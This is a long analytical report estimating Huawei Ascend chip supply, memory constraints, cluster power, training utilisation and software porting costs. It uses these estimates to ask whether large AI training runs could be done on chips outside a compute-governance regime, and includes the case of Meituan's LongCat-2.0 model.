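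If the reported 20% to 40% yield applied to 665 mm² dies, the same defect density would give a yield of 38% to 58% for the 950's smaller dies. The cost of a good die is the price of a wafer divided by the number of good dies on it. At a guessed $10,000 a wafer, a good 950 die costs between $120 and $185, so the two in each chip cost at most $370. Even at three times that wafer price, they would cost about $1,100, against the quoted price of $37,300 for a 950DT. Wafer prices are rising. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the spring quarter and told customers to expect "fairer pricing."

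On these numbers, poor logic yields add little to the price of an Ascend. The Financial Times reported that the production line first made money at a 40% yield, which suggests that the true costs are higher, perhaps because Huawei was spreading large fixed costs over few chips. Low yield does more damage by using up wafers than by raising the price of each chip.

Even so, wafer supply doesn't seem to limit Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026. It assumes that one package in five fails, so Huawei would need about 2.7 million good dies. To supply them, SMIC would need about 4,100 wafers a month at a 38% yield, or about 7,800 at 20%. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

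In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) nevertheless say that this limited capacity constrains China's effort to replace Nvidia more immediately than chip design does. The two views are compatible if Huawei gets wafers before most other designers. Phone processors use the same production lines, and a smaller designer may well find no wafers left.

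### Why memory sets the limit

HBM is hard to make because it consists of stacked memory dies, and a bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports yields of about 70% for SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, and 20% to 30% for CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If a stack of eight fails whenever one layer is bad, a 96% success rate per layer gives a yield of about 70%, roughly SK Hynix's level, while an 84% success rate gives about 25%, roughly CXMT's.

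Until now Huawei has relied on foreign memory. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent seven million stacks to China between those dates, and Chinese buyers had about 13 million in total. A 910C uses eight stacks of 16 GB, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

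Epoch AI estimates what was left of it by the start of 2026:

- If 80% of the hoard went to Huawei, the company had 10.4 million stacks.
- It had used about 7.6 million in earlier 910Bs and 910Cs, counting the memory lost in failed packages.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same 80% packaging yield.

Smuggled memory adds to this. Epoch AI thinks smuggling in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, and that memory smuggled in 2026 will go into 80,000 950DTs. It calls these figures highly speculative. It inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors allegedly involved, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the 144 GB in a full 950DT costs about $2,200, several times as much as the logic dies. Reuters' sources say memory bought through unofficial channels can cost several times more than normal.

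Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Apart from smuggled memory, Huawei will then depend on CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they can supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each. The same memory would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144 GB version. The estimate also depends on timing, because CXMT was expanding its HBM lines sixfold during the year and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI's two adjustments for timing together cut its result by a factor of four.

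Later evidence suggests that 240,000 is too high. Reuters reported at the end of October that CXMT expected only limited production of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200, within the next two months. In tests it performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. That might still be good enough for the 950DT. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported a year earlier that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3. But 240,000 chips would use about 1.2 million stacks of HBM, and according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei is shipping memory under its own brand without naming the source, so some of it may be foreign.

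China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that memory is the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues note that China asked for looser controls on HBM, but not for better lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Huawei is using the 950PR to get around the shortage. It calls the chip's memory HBM, but Epoch AI believes it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Using this memory gives Huawei hundreds of thousands of extra chips, each with half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning. Their objection is fair for generating rollouts but weaker for pre-training.

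### How many Ascends there are

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. To add up different models, Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by the H100's. A 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100 and either 950 model as 0.51.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Low-bandwidth memory, probably CXMT's | 750,000 | 379,000 |
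| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output will be just under 4% of that, and only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output this year, and Epoch AI expects them to stay around 1% through 2028. The 0.5% figure leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably also Chinese. With the 950PR included, Huawei's output that needs no foreign memory is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

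Other forecasts for 2026 range from one to two million Ascends, which McGuire uses as median and deliberately aggressive cases. With each total split equally between 910Cs and 950s, that is about 650,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Estimates for 2025 varied more widely, from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 AI chips for all of China to Patel and colleagues' 805,000 Ascends. The higher figure looks more accurate because Epoch AI estimates 800,000, though the two estimates partly share sources.

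Chips from earlier years also count towards the ceiling. Based on Patel and colleagues' shipment figures for 2024 and 2025, Huawei's customers had about 770,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, so they should have around 1.6 million by the end of the year. Some of the early chips are slow 910Bs, and nearly all of them are presumably needed for other work.

### Other Chinese chips

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, according to Epoch AI, so the rest of the industry would add roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents this year. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 chips in 2025, and it aims for 500,000 in 2026. That target looks doubtful, since Popa (2026) notes in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its shipments to ByteDance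 to 100,000 this year, according to TrendForce. Biren disclosed just over 10,000 chips in use.

A developer can't easily add these chips to an Ascend cluster. Pre-training is tightly synchronised, so the slowest chips would limit the speed of the whole run. Chips from different makers also use different software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several vendors' chips. Developers can still use the other chips for running finished models, small experiments and fine-tuning, which frees Ascends for the main run.

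### One large run against a year of output

Huawei's share of Nvidia's output matters for competition between national industries. A developer trying to avoid a governance mechanism only needs enough chips for its own model. Consider a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 20 times Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, completed in 100 days:

H100-equivalents needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × seconds × MFU × goodput)

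Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress, excluding time lost to failures and restarts. Cunningham assumes an MFU of 30% and a goodput of 40% to 75% for large Ascend clusters. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in BF16, so under these assumptions the 100-day run (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) needs 260,000 H100-equivalents at 75% goodput and 490,000 at 40%.

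| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Share of Ascend output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Kimi K3, estimated) | 12,500–23,000 | 1–3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 52,000–98,000 | 6–11% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 260,000–490,000 | 30–55% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3–2.4 million | 150–280% |

A year of Ascend production is therefore enough for one to three simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or dozens the size of Kimi K3's. With all of 2026's Ascends, a developer could do at most about 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is too little for a single run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

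Cunningham says the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model, with the rest going to experiments, smaller trial versions and post-training. If so, a whole programme built around the 5 × 10²⁶ run would need 360,000 to 670,000 H100-equivalents for a full year. The 2026 output could support one or two such programmes.

In BF16, the run would require concentrating between 515,000 and 965,000 Ascend 950s in one cluster. That is three to six times the 160,000 that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run finished models. Huawei makes about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month, so filling the cluster would take its entire output for three and a half to seven months. During that time, its other customers, mainly companies that need chips to serve their users, would get none. Epoch AI expects only 320,000 950DTs this year, so much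 of the cluster would have to be 950PRs.

A developer could also halve the number of chips it needs by training in FP8, if utilisation held up, although that rules out the 910C. Training for 200 days instead of 100 would halve the number again. With both changes, the run would need between 130,000 and 240,000 Ascend 950s, and an order the size of DeepSeek's could be enough. In that case, the supply limit would make the run longer and add some numerical risk, but wouldn't prevent it.

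The limit on the number of Ascends may not matter to a developer outside China. The 260,000 to 490,000 H100-equivalents are only 1% to 2% of what Nvidia will make in 2026, and a mandate also won't cover the Nvidia chips already in foreign data centres when it takes effect.

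## Cluster scale, power and utilisation

Several hundred thousand Ascends are of little use for pre-training unless they can work as one machine. Because each chip is weak, Huawei has put much of its effort into the network that connects them. Its systems can do more total arithmetic than Nvidia's racks but draw far more power. How much of that capacity a training run uses depends on software that is still catching up with Nvidia's.

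### Scale-up domains

Two networks connect the chips in a large cluster. A fast one links the chips within a limited group, called the scale-up domain, and a slower one links the groups. Chips that split a layer of the model have to exchange partial results several times per layer, so developers try to keep that traffic inside the domain. Groups that train separate copies of the model on different data need less bandwidth, because they mainly combine their results at the end of each training step.

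Nvidia's high-bandwidth domain is one rack of 72 chips. Each chip can send 0.9 TB/s within the rack but only 0.1 TB/s outside it, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910Cs over 12 racks and adds four racks of switches. Copper cables lose too much signal over such distances, so optical links connect the racks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports 6,912 optical transceivers in one system, or 18 per chip.

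| System | Chips in the domain | Sending speed per chip (TB/s) | BF16 total (PFLOPS) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | 300 | Non-blocking |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 1.0 | about 4,100 | Hierarchical |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | 0.9 | 180 | Non-blocking |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.8 | 288 | Non-blocking |

The Atlas 950 has over a hundred times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, but its slightly higher link speed in this table doesn't measure the same thing as Nvidia's. In a non-blocking network, every chip can send at full speed at once, whichever chip it is sending to. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so the Atlas 950 connects them in levels: 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the full system. Its 1 TB/s is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, which doesn't guarantee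 that the data arrives at that rate.

Suppose the links out of each cabinet can carry 16 TB/s (an invented figure), a quarter of what its 64 chips can send. If the chips send data only within their own cabinet, each gets the full 1 TB/s. If each chip instead spreads its traffic evenly over a pod of 1,024, about 94% of the data has to leave the cabinet. That puts 60 TB/s of traffic on links that can carry 16 TB/s, so the exchange takes almost four times as long and each chip gets about 0.27 TB/s. At that rate, a chip exchanges data more slowly than one in a CloudMatrix 384, even though its advertised link speed is still 1 TB/s.

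The real ratio is unknown because, as Epoch AI notes, Huawei doesn't publish the speed between distant pairs of chips or the total capacity between the two halves of the system. Either number would be enough to work out how much the hierarchy slows a given job.

Running mixture-of-experts models is the work best suited to a large domain. The experts that a token needs may sit on any of hundreds of chips, and the messages are tiny, so the delay per message matters more than bandwidth. Spreading the experts out also leaves each chip fewer to hold, which helps when the chip is weak. Nvidia's chips are strong enough to keep most of this traffic within a domain of 72 chips.

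### Has the Atlas 950 shipped?

Smaller versions are already in use. Huawei announced in September that its Ascend 950 supernodes, its name for these systems, had entered commercial use and that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C generation, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). It didn't give the size of the 950 systems. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) said rentals of such clusters would open on 30 September in China and 30 November in the rest of the world.

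Every working system with a known size has at most 1,024 chips. The machine that Huawei showed at a Shanghai conference in July had 16 cabinets of 64 chips each (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the same configuration at an October conference in Jinan. A liquid-cooled cluster of 950DTs that opened in Shanghai in September holds up to 1,024 chips, and a second cluster started operating in Shantou in mid-November, according to *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (ServerNews, 2026).

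Press coverage often attributes the demonstration machine's performance to the full design. The widely quoted 2 EFLOPS (2,000 PFLOPS) at FP4 is the total for 1,024 chips at 2 PFLOPS each. A full system would provide eight times that.

Epoch AI expected the 8,192-chip version in the last quarter of 2026, but as of early December there is no public sign of one in operation. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would fill about 20 such systems. Huawei's next-generation system may be smaller. Epoch AI lists a 15,488-chip Atlas 960 for late 2027, but the 960 system that Huawei presented in September connects 4,096 chips.

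### Power

A CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW and a GB200 rack 145 kW, according to the SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. These figures cover the whole system, including switches and optics. Dividing them by the BF16 speeds gives 1.87 watts per TFLOPS for Huawei and 0.81 for Nvidia, so Huawei's system needs 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. The SemiAnalysis article gives the ratio as 2.5 in its text and 2.6 in its subtitle.

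There seems to be no such public figure for the Atlas 950. If the system draws 1 to 1.5 kW per chip, a guess based on the 910C's 1.46 kW, it needs 2 to 3 watts per TFLOPS at BF16, which is no better than the CloudMatrix 384. A developer gains efficiency from the 950 only by training in FP8, which halves the watts per TFLOPS, but a GB300 gains just as much from FP8. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. The claim probably refers to running models at FP4, since Rubin's BF16 speed is less than double the B300's.

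Optics account for part of Huawei's power disadvantage. Huawei says that 5,500 optical units of a new type replace 40,000 conventional modules in the 4,096-chip Atlas 960, saving more than 550 kW. That is about 134 watts per chip, or roughly a tenth of the power a 910C system draws per chip.

Over four years of continuous use, a 910C drawing 1.46 kW consumes about 51,000 kWh, and a GB200 about 71,000. The table below uses assumed round tariffs of 9 cents per kWh for American industry and 6 cents for China's inland provinces, and a GB200 price of $40,000, the same as that assumed for a B300. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips, so the last row halves the Chinese tariff for the Ascend.

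| Tariff | Ascend 910C, four years | Share of chip price | Nvidia GB200, four years | Share of chip price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 9 cents | $4,600 | 28% | $6,400 | 16% |
| Inland China, 6 cents | $3,100 | 19% | $4,200 | 11% |
| Inland China with discount, 3 cents | $1,500 | 9% | not eligible | – |

Cooling would add perhaps 10% to 30% to each bill. The 950DT's quoted price of $37,300 is so high that electricity at 6 cents would come to only 6% to 8% of it.

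Electricity changes the cost penalty only slightly. On chip prices alone, BF16 arithmetic costs 1.2 times as much on a 910C as on a B300. Adding four years of electricity at the American tariff for both chips raises the ratio to 1.3. If the Ascend's owner gets the Chinese discount while the Nvidia owner pays American rates, the ratio is 1.1.

Power matters more when a developer can't buy enough of it. The 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP discussed above would draw 480 to 900 MW on 910Cs, against 210 to 390 MW on GB200s at the same utilisation. The higher demand is manageable in China. Patel and colleagues point out that since about 2011 the country has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid, and conclude that it is short of chips but has spare power.

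A company in Europe or the Gulf with a fixed grid connection, by contrast, is limited by power. With 100 MW it could run about 123 EFLOPS of GB200s or 53 EFLOPS of 910Cs. Choosing the uncovered 910Cs would therefore cut its computing capacity by more than half, and a lower chip price wouldn't help because the site would have no power to run more of them.

### Where training time goes

Engineers calculate a run's MFU from the number of tokens it processes per second:

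MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second)

Multiplying this by goodput, which accounts for time lost to failures and restarts, gives the share of the hardware's peak throughput that the developer gets over the whole run.

The most detailed public account of where an Ascend cluster loses time is *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and trained all of its parameters further on 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384. With the publicly available set-up, MFU was 11.67%. A profile of the work showed what the chips were doing:

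| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Combining results within layers and between copies of the model | 25.2% |
| Passing data between pipeline stages | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2% |
| Computation | 47.8% |

The expert traffic, which Huawei's large domain handles best, took little time. Most of the communication came from the other ways of dividing the model, partly because of the size of the chip's memory. Software treats the two dies of a 910C as separate devices with 64 GB each, so a simple set-up must split every layer across four devices to fit the model. Each split creates more partial results that the devices have to combine.

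Pipeline waiting arises because developers also cut the model crosswise, giving the early layers to one group of chips and later ones to others. A group can't begin until the one before it has passed something on. With p stages and a batch divided into m equal pieces, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

The Shenzhen team used eight stages. With 32 pieces, for example, the chips would be idle 18% of the time. Giving each group two thinner, non-adjacent slices of the model roughly halves the waiting, since each slice takes half as long to finish. The team also found that stages with unequal amounts of work add further delay.

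The computation was also inefficient. Only a third of computation time went to matrix multiplication, the work that the chip's peak speed measures. Matrix multiplication therefore took up about 16% of the total time, which largely explains the MFU of 11.67%. During the dense and expert multiplications, however, the matrix units were busy 85% to 95% of the time.

The remaining two thirds of the computation was mostly moving data. One step launched 206,503 kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. More than half finished in under 20 microseconds. The slowest kernel, which took 17% of the computing time, calculated corrections for DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method that relates each token to only a selection of earlier ones. The chip's arithmetic units were busy less than a tenth of the time this kernel ran, because the kernel was mostly fetching data scattered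 across memory.

The team raised MFU to 34.22%, almost three times the starting value. It split the attention layers across two devices instead of four and kept each expert whole. It moved the optimizer states into the host computer's memory, fetching one chunk while the chip updated another. It also merged chains of small kernels into single ones, which cut the launches for one activation function from 5,376 to 896 and made it run almost nine times as fast.

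The same chips therefore did nearly three times as much useful work after a software change. No other factor in the cost penalty has changed this much on the same hardware. A developer using the standard recipe on Ascends may need three times as many chips as one with a strong engineering team.

### Measured utilisation on Ascend and Nvidia chips

Huawei's own papers reported respectable utilisation a year earlier. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports an MFU above 50% for a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascends. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% for a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000. Dense models are easier to run efficiently because every token uses every parameter, so the multiplications are large and regular and no tokens have to be sent between experts.

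The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, gives an unusually full account of training on Nvidia chips. Reflection pre-trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, on 6,144 GB300s. MFU was 21% at steady speed and 18% on average.

| Training run | Chips | Model | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascends | Dense, 135 billion | over 50% |
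| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascends | Mixture of experts, 718 billion | 30% |
| T-Rex | Ascend 910Cs | Mixture of experts, 1.6 trillion | 11.67%, later 34.22% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | Mixture of experts, 501 billion | 21% steady, 18% average |

Taken at face value, the utilisation figures make Ascends look like the more efficient chips. Based on data-sheet speeds, a 910C at 34.22% utilisation does 0.27 PFLOPS of useful work and a B300 at 21% does 0.47. At $16,400 and $40,000 respectively, the 910C would be about 28% cheaper per useful operation, and the cost penalty would be less than 1.

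That comparison is wrong for several reasons. One is that MFU is a percentage of a different peak on each chip. A B300 finishes its multiplications almost three times as fast as a 910C, so the same delay for communication or memory takes up a larger share of its time. The faster chip therefore has a lower MFU even if the rest of the system is equally good.

The models differ too. Beam activates less than 5% of its parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic relative to the data it has to move. When Reflection later trained the same model on longer texts, on the same type of chip, MFU fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that fall arises because Reflection's MFU calculation leaves out the arithmetic inside the attention mechanism, which was only about 2% of the total in pre-training but grows with the length of the text. T-Rex also measured further training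 of a finished model, whereas Beam's figure covers a complete pre-training run with all its restarts.

*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more closely matched comparison. It trained one small model, MiniCPM5 1B, on both kinds of chip and counted every operation in the same way. With the standard software for each chip, MFU was 48.5% on H100s and 40.2% on Ascend 910s. After an AI agent rewrote the software, MFU rose to 50.8% on H100s and 46.4% on Ascend 910s. The Ascend's utilisation disadvantage was therefore a factor of 1.2 before the rewrite and 1.1 after it.

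Those tests used only two chips, so they capture few of the problems of a cluster. On 32 Ascends, the standard software's MFU on the same model fell to 33.6%. Even so, the two-chip results make the twofold disadvantage implied by Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 look high for a team that has done the engineering work. That estimate implied 44% MFU for Nvidia chips on a very sparse model, and Beam reached less than half of that.

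### Failures and restarts

Beam's pre-training also lost time to failures. At its steady speed, the run would have processed its 23.8 trillion tokens in about 13 days, but it took 21.9. Goodput was 77.0%, so about five days of the run added nothing to the final model. For 1.7 of those days, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. The job also recovered from 103 interruptions, and training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes, for a total of less than a day. The remaining time, roughly two and a half days, must have gone on longer outages and on repeating work done since the last saved copy.

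Goodput doesn't include the slowdown after each restart, when the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection counts this slowdown as lower MFU, which is why MFU averaged 18% but was 21% in steady running. Multiplying the average by goodput shows that the run used about 14% of the chips' peak compute for productive training. Cunningham's assumptions for large Ascend clusters, an MFU of 30% and a goodput of 40% to 75%, give a range of 12% to 22%. That range depends on an assumed goodput, because no developer seems to have published a measurement at that scale.

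Weak chips make this problem worse because a developer needs more of them. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, a figure 陶 uses to argue for Huawei's approach. That is about one interruption a day for every 2,000 chips, and Beam's rate was closer to one for every 1,200. Under Cunningham's assumptions, finishing the 5 × 10²⁶ run in 100 days would take at least 515,000 Ascend 950s. At these rates, a cluster of that size would be interrupted every three to six minutes, usually before it could complete a ten-minute restart. A cluster with a fifth as many GB300s would be interrupted every 17 to 29 minutes, which is hardly workable either. Anyone training at this scale needs software that can continue the run without the failed group of chips, but the Ascend cluster would need it five times as often.

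Optical links add to the risk of failure because large networks have more parts, and Epoch AI expects them to fail more often than a 72-chip rack. Huawei claims 99.8% availability for its new 960 system, which uses fewer optical modules, but a system can be available while the training job on it is restarting.

Much of the loss is avoidable. Near the end of the run, Reflection relaunched the job with better alerts, a different checkpoint schedule and stricter detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% on the same chips. An Ascend operator could make similar improvements, although Reflection needed weeks of running at full scale to learn what to fix.

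### CANN and the cost of porting

CANN is the software layer between an AI framework and an Ascend chip, as CUDA is for Nvidia. It contains the kernels, the tools for writing new ones and the routines that chips use to communicate. Huawei released it in 2018, more than a decade after CUDA, and Epoch AI judges it years behind CUDA. Huawei made it fully open source at the end of 2025. By August 2026 the project had 12.4 million lines of code and more than 3,500 developers active each month, according to 陶.

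A developer moving a model from Nvidia to Ascend can usually keep the parts written in a common framework such as PyTorch, but the kernels beneath the framework are hard to move. On an Nvidia chip, a programmer describes what one of many small threads should do, and the hardware handles much of the scheduling. An Ascend kernel works on whole blocks of numbers at once, and the programmer decides how to divide the data, which level of on-chip memory holds each block and when to move it. Each kernel also needs a matching program on the host computer. If the programmer neglects these details, the kernel may give correct results but run several times too slowly.

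New model designs keep reopening the gap. The slowest kernels in T-Rex were for a form of attention that DeepSeek had only recently introduced. Developers using Nvidia chips can often find a fast version that somebody has already published. Reflection, for example, took its attention and expert-communication kernels from open-source projects. But Nvidia users sometimes have kernel problems too. When Reflection moved to Blackwell chips, it found an error in the new attention kernel and changed the shape of its model to avoid it.

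Porting costs little compared with the chips. If 100 engineers at $300,000 each, both invented figures, spent a year on it, they would cost $30 million. That is about 1% of even the low estimate of $2.56 billion for DeepSeek's order of 950DTs, and tripling the MFU of such a cluster would be worth far more. The delay is harder to absorb, because a laboratory that spends a year porting falls behind its competitors. A laboratory that switches for a single secret run also can't spread the cost of porting over other runs. Porting is a greater burden for small developers, because it takes much the same work for 1,000 chips as for 100,000.

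AI agents have begun to do this work. The T-Rex team built one called AuraKernel, which uses a mathematical model of the chip to make a first guess at how to divide the data. It then repeatedly edits the kernel, compiles it, checks its output and times it on a real Ascend chip. It keeps a change only if the kernel is correct and at least 2% faster. Across 14 operations written in Triton, a general-purpose kernel language, it doubled the speed on average and raised it almost twelvefold in the best case.

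AuraKernel made the sparse-attention kernel, the largest bottleneck, up to 1.24 times as fast, which saves only about 3% of the total computing time. Most of the rise in MFU must therefore have come from dividing the model differently and merging small kernels. According to the published account, human engineers played a larger part in those tasks.

ForgeTrain goes further by having an agent write the entire training program. The agent starts with an empty repository and must reproduce an established framework's calculations bit for bit before it may rearrange them for speed. Humans only set up the task. On Ascends, the resulting programs beat the standard software after three to five rounds of revision, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on H100s. The gains were also larger on Ascends, at 15.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 33.2% for one with 130 million, compared with 5% to 9% for dense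 models on H100s. One would expect this if human programmers had left more room for improvement on the less familiar chip.

The rewritten software trained nearly identical models. In a longer run of the 1-billion-parameter model on 32 Ascends, the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226. The version trained with the agent's code scored four to five points lower on two of eight benchmarks and higher on four others. Most of the work used Anthropic's Claude, but GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, wrote a working program for the smallest model, so a Chinese laboratory without access to Claude could already do some of this.

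Nobody has yet shown an agent doing the same for a frontier model on thousands of Ascends, where communication and failures are the main problems. But much of the porting cost came from the shortage of people who can write good Ascend software, and agents ease that shortage more for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's.

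## What completed and failed training runs show

Estimates based on data sheets and utilisation figures can miss problems that arise when a whole cluster has to run for weeks. Several Chinese developers have now finished long runs on domestic chips, and at least one has given up. The completed runs leave little doubt that pre-training on uncovered chips is possible, but they are much weaker evidence about cost because hardly any developers publish what they spent.

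### LongCat-2.0

The strongest example of a completed run is LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token, and was pre-trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. According to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, the full training run and large-scale deployment both used "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip built for one kind of work). Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that the cluster had 50,000 chips and that Meituan did not name their maker. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

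Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that their hardware supports the model. This presumably means that the finished model runs on their chips, so the confirmations don't show whose chips trained it.

Meituan also says the run had no rollbacks, meaning it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model because the model had gone wrong. That claim doesn't cover ordinary interruptions, which would stop a cluster of 50,000 chips about 25 times a day at the rate Meta saw with Llama 3.1.

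Cunningham's outside estimate puts the run at about 10²⁵ FLOP, based on six operations per active parameter per token, with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens. Assuming chips of the Ascend 910B class and the 30% MFU of Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, that takes about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or roughly 33 days on 50,000 chips. At that MFU and the 910B's peak of 0.376 PFLOPS, the computation alone would take about a million accelerator-days, so the estimate implies a goodput of about 60%. Across Cunningham's goodput range of 40% to 75%, the run would take 28 to 52 days.

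*LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical post by the browser company Tabbit, says that pre-training took more than a month. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, relays a Chinese article that puts model FLOPs utilization (MFU) above 30%.

The version of the model card that Meituan posted before releasing the weights fits Cunningham's estimate less well. It says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours", but 910Bs would need 7.5 million hours even at 100% of peak, and Cunningham estimates 41 million. Cunningham calls the estimate consistent with Meituan's report, so Meituan probably meant accelerator-days.

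### Which chip Meituan used

Meituan said that its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, an 80 GB version of the H100 made for China. Cunningham thinks this rules out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and suggests the 64 GB 910B or something comparable. Others infer the 910C from much the same evidence, which xyzlabs says is the network speed and the 64 GB attached to each of the chip's two dies. Since software treats each die as a separate device, an engineer could truthfully describe a 910C cluster as made of 64 GB accelerators.

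Huawei very likely made the chips. Tabbit notes that Meituan's post acknowledges HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips. The post also describes supernodes of up to 48 machines. With eight chips in each machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in a CloudMatrix 384. This match favours the 910C.

The count of 50,000 could then refer to either chips or dies. The next table is based on an assumed run of 31 days, the shortest that fits "more than a month".

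| What "50,000 chips" means | Cluster's BF16 peak (EFLOPS) | Share of peak used | Goodput if MFU was 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 910Bs | 19 | 20% | 67% |
| 50,000 910Cs | 39 | 10% | 32% |
| 25,000 910Cs, counted as dies | 20 | 19% | 64% |

A goodput of 32% would be strange for a run that went as smoothly as Meituan says, so the first or third reading is more likely. Under either reading, the cluster's peak speed is equal to that of about 19,000 H100s, or fewer than 9,000 B300s. That is large by Chinese standards, but smaller than the figure of 50,000 chips suggests.

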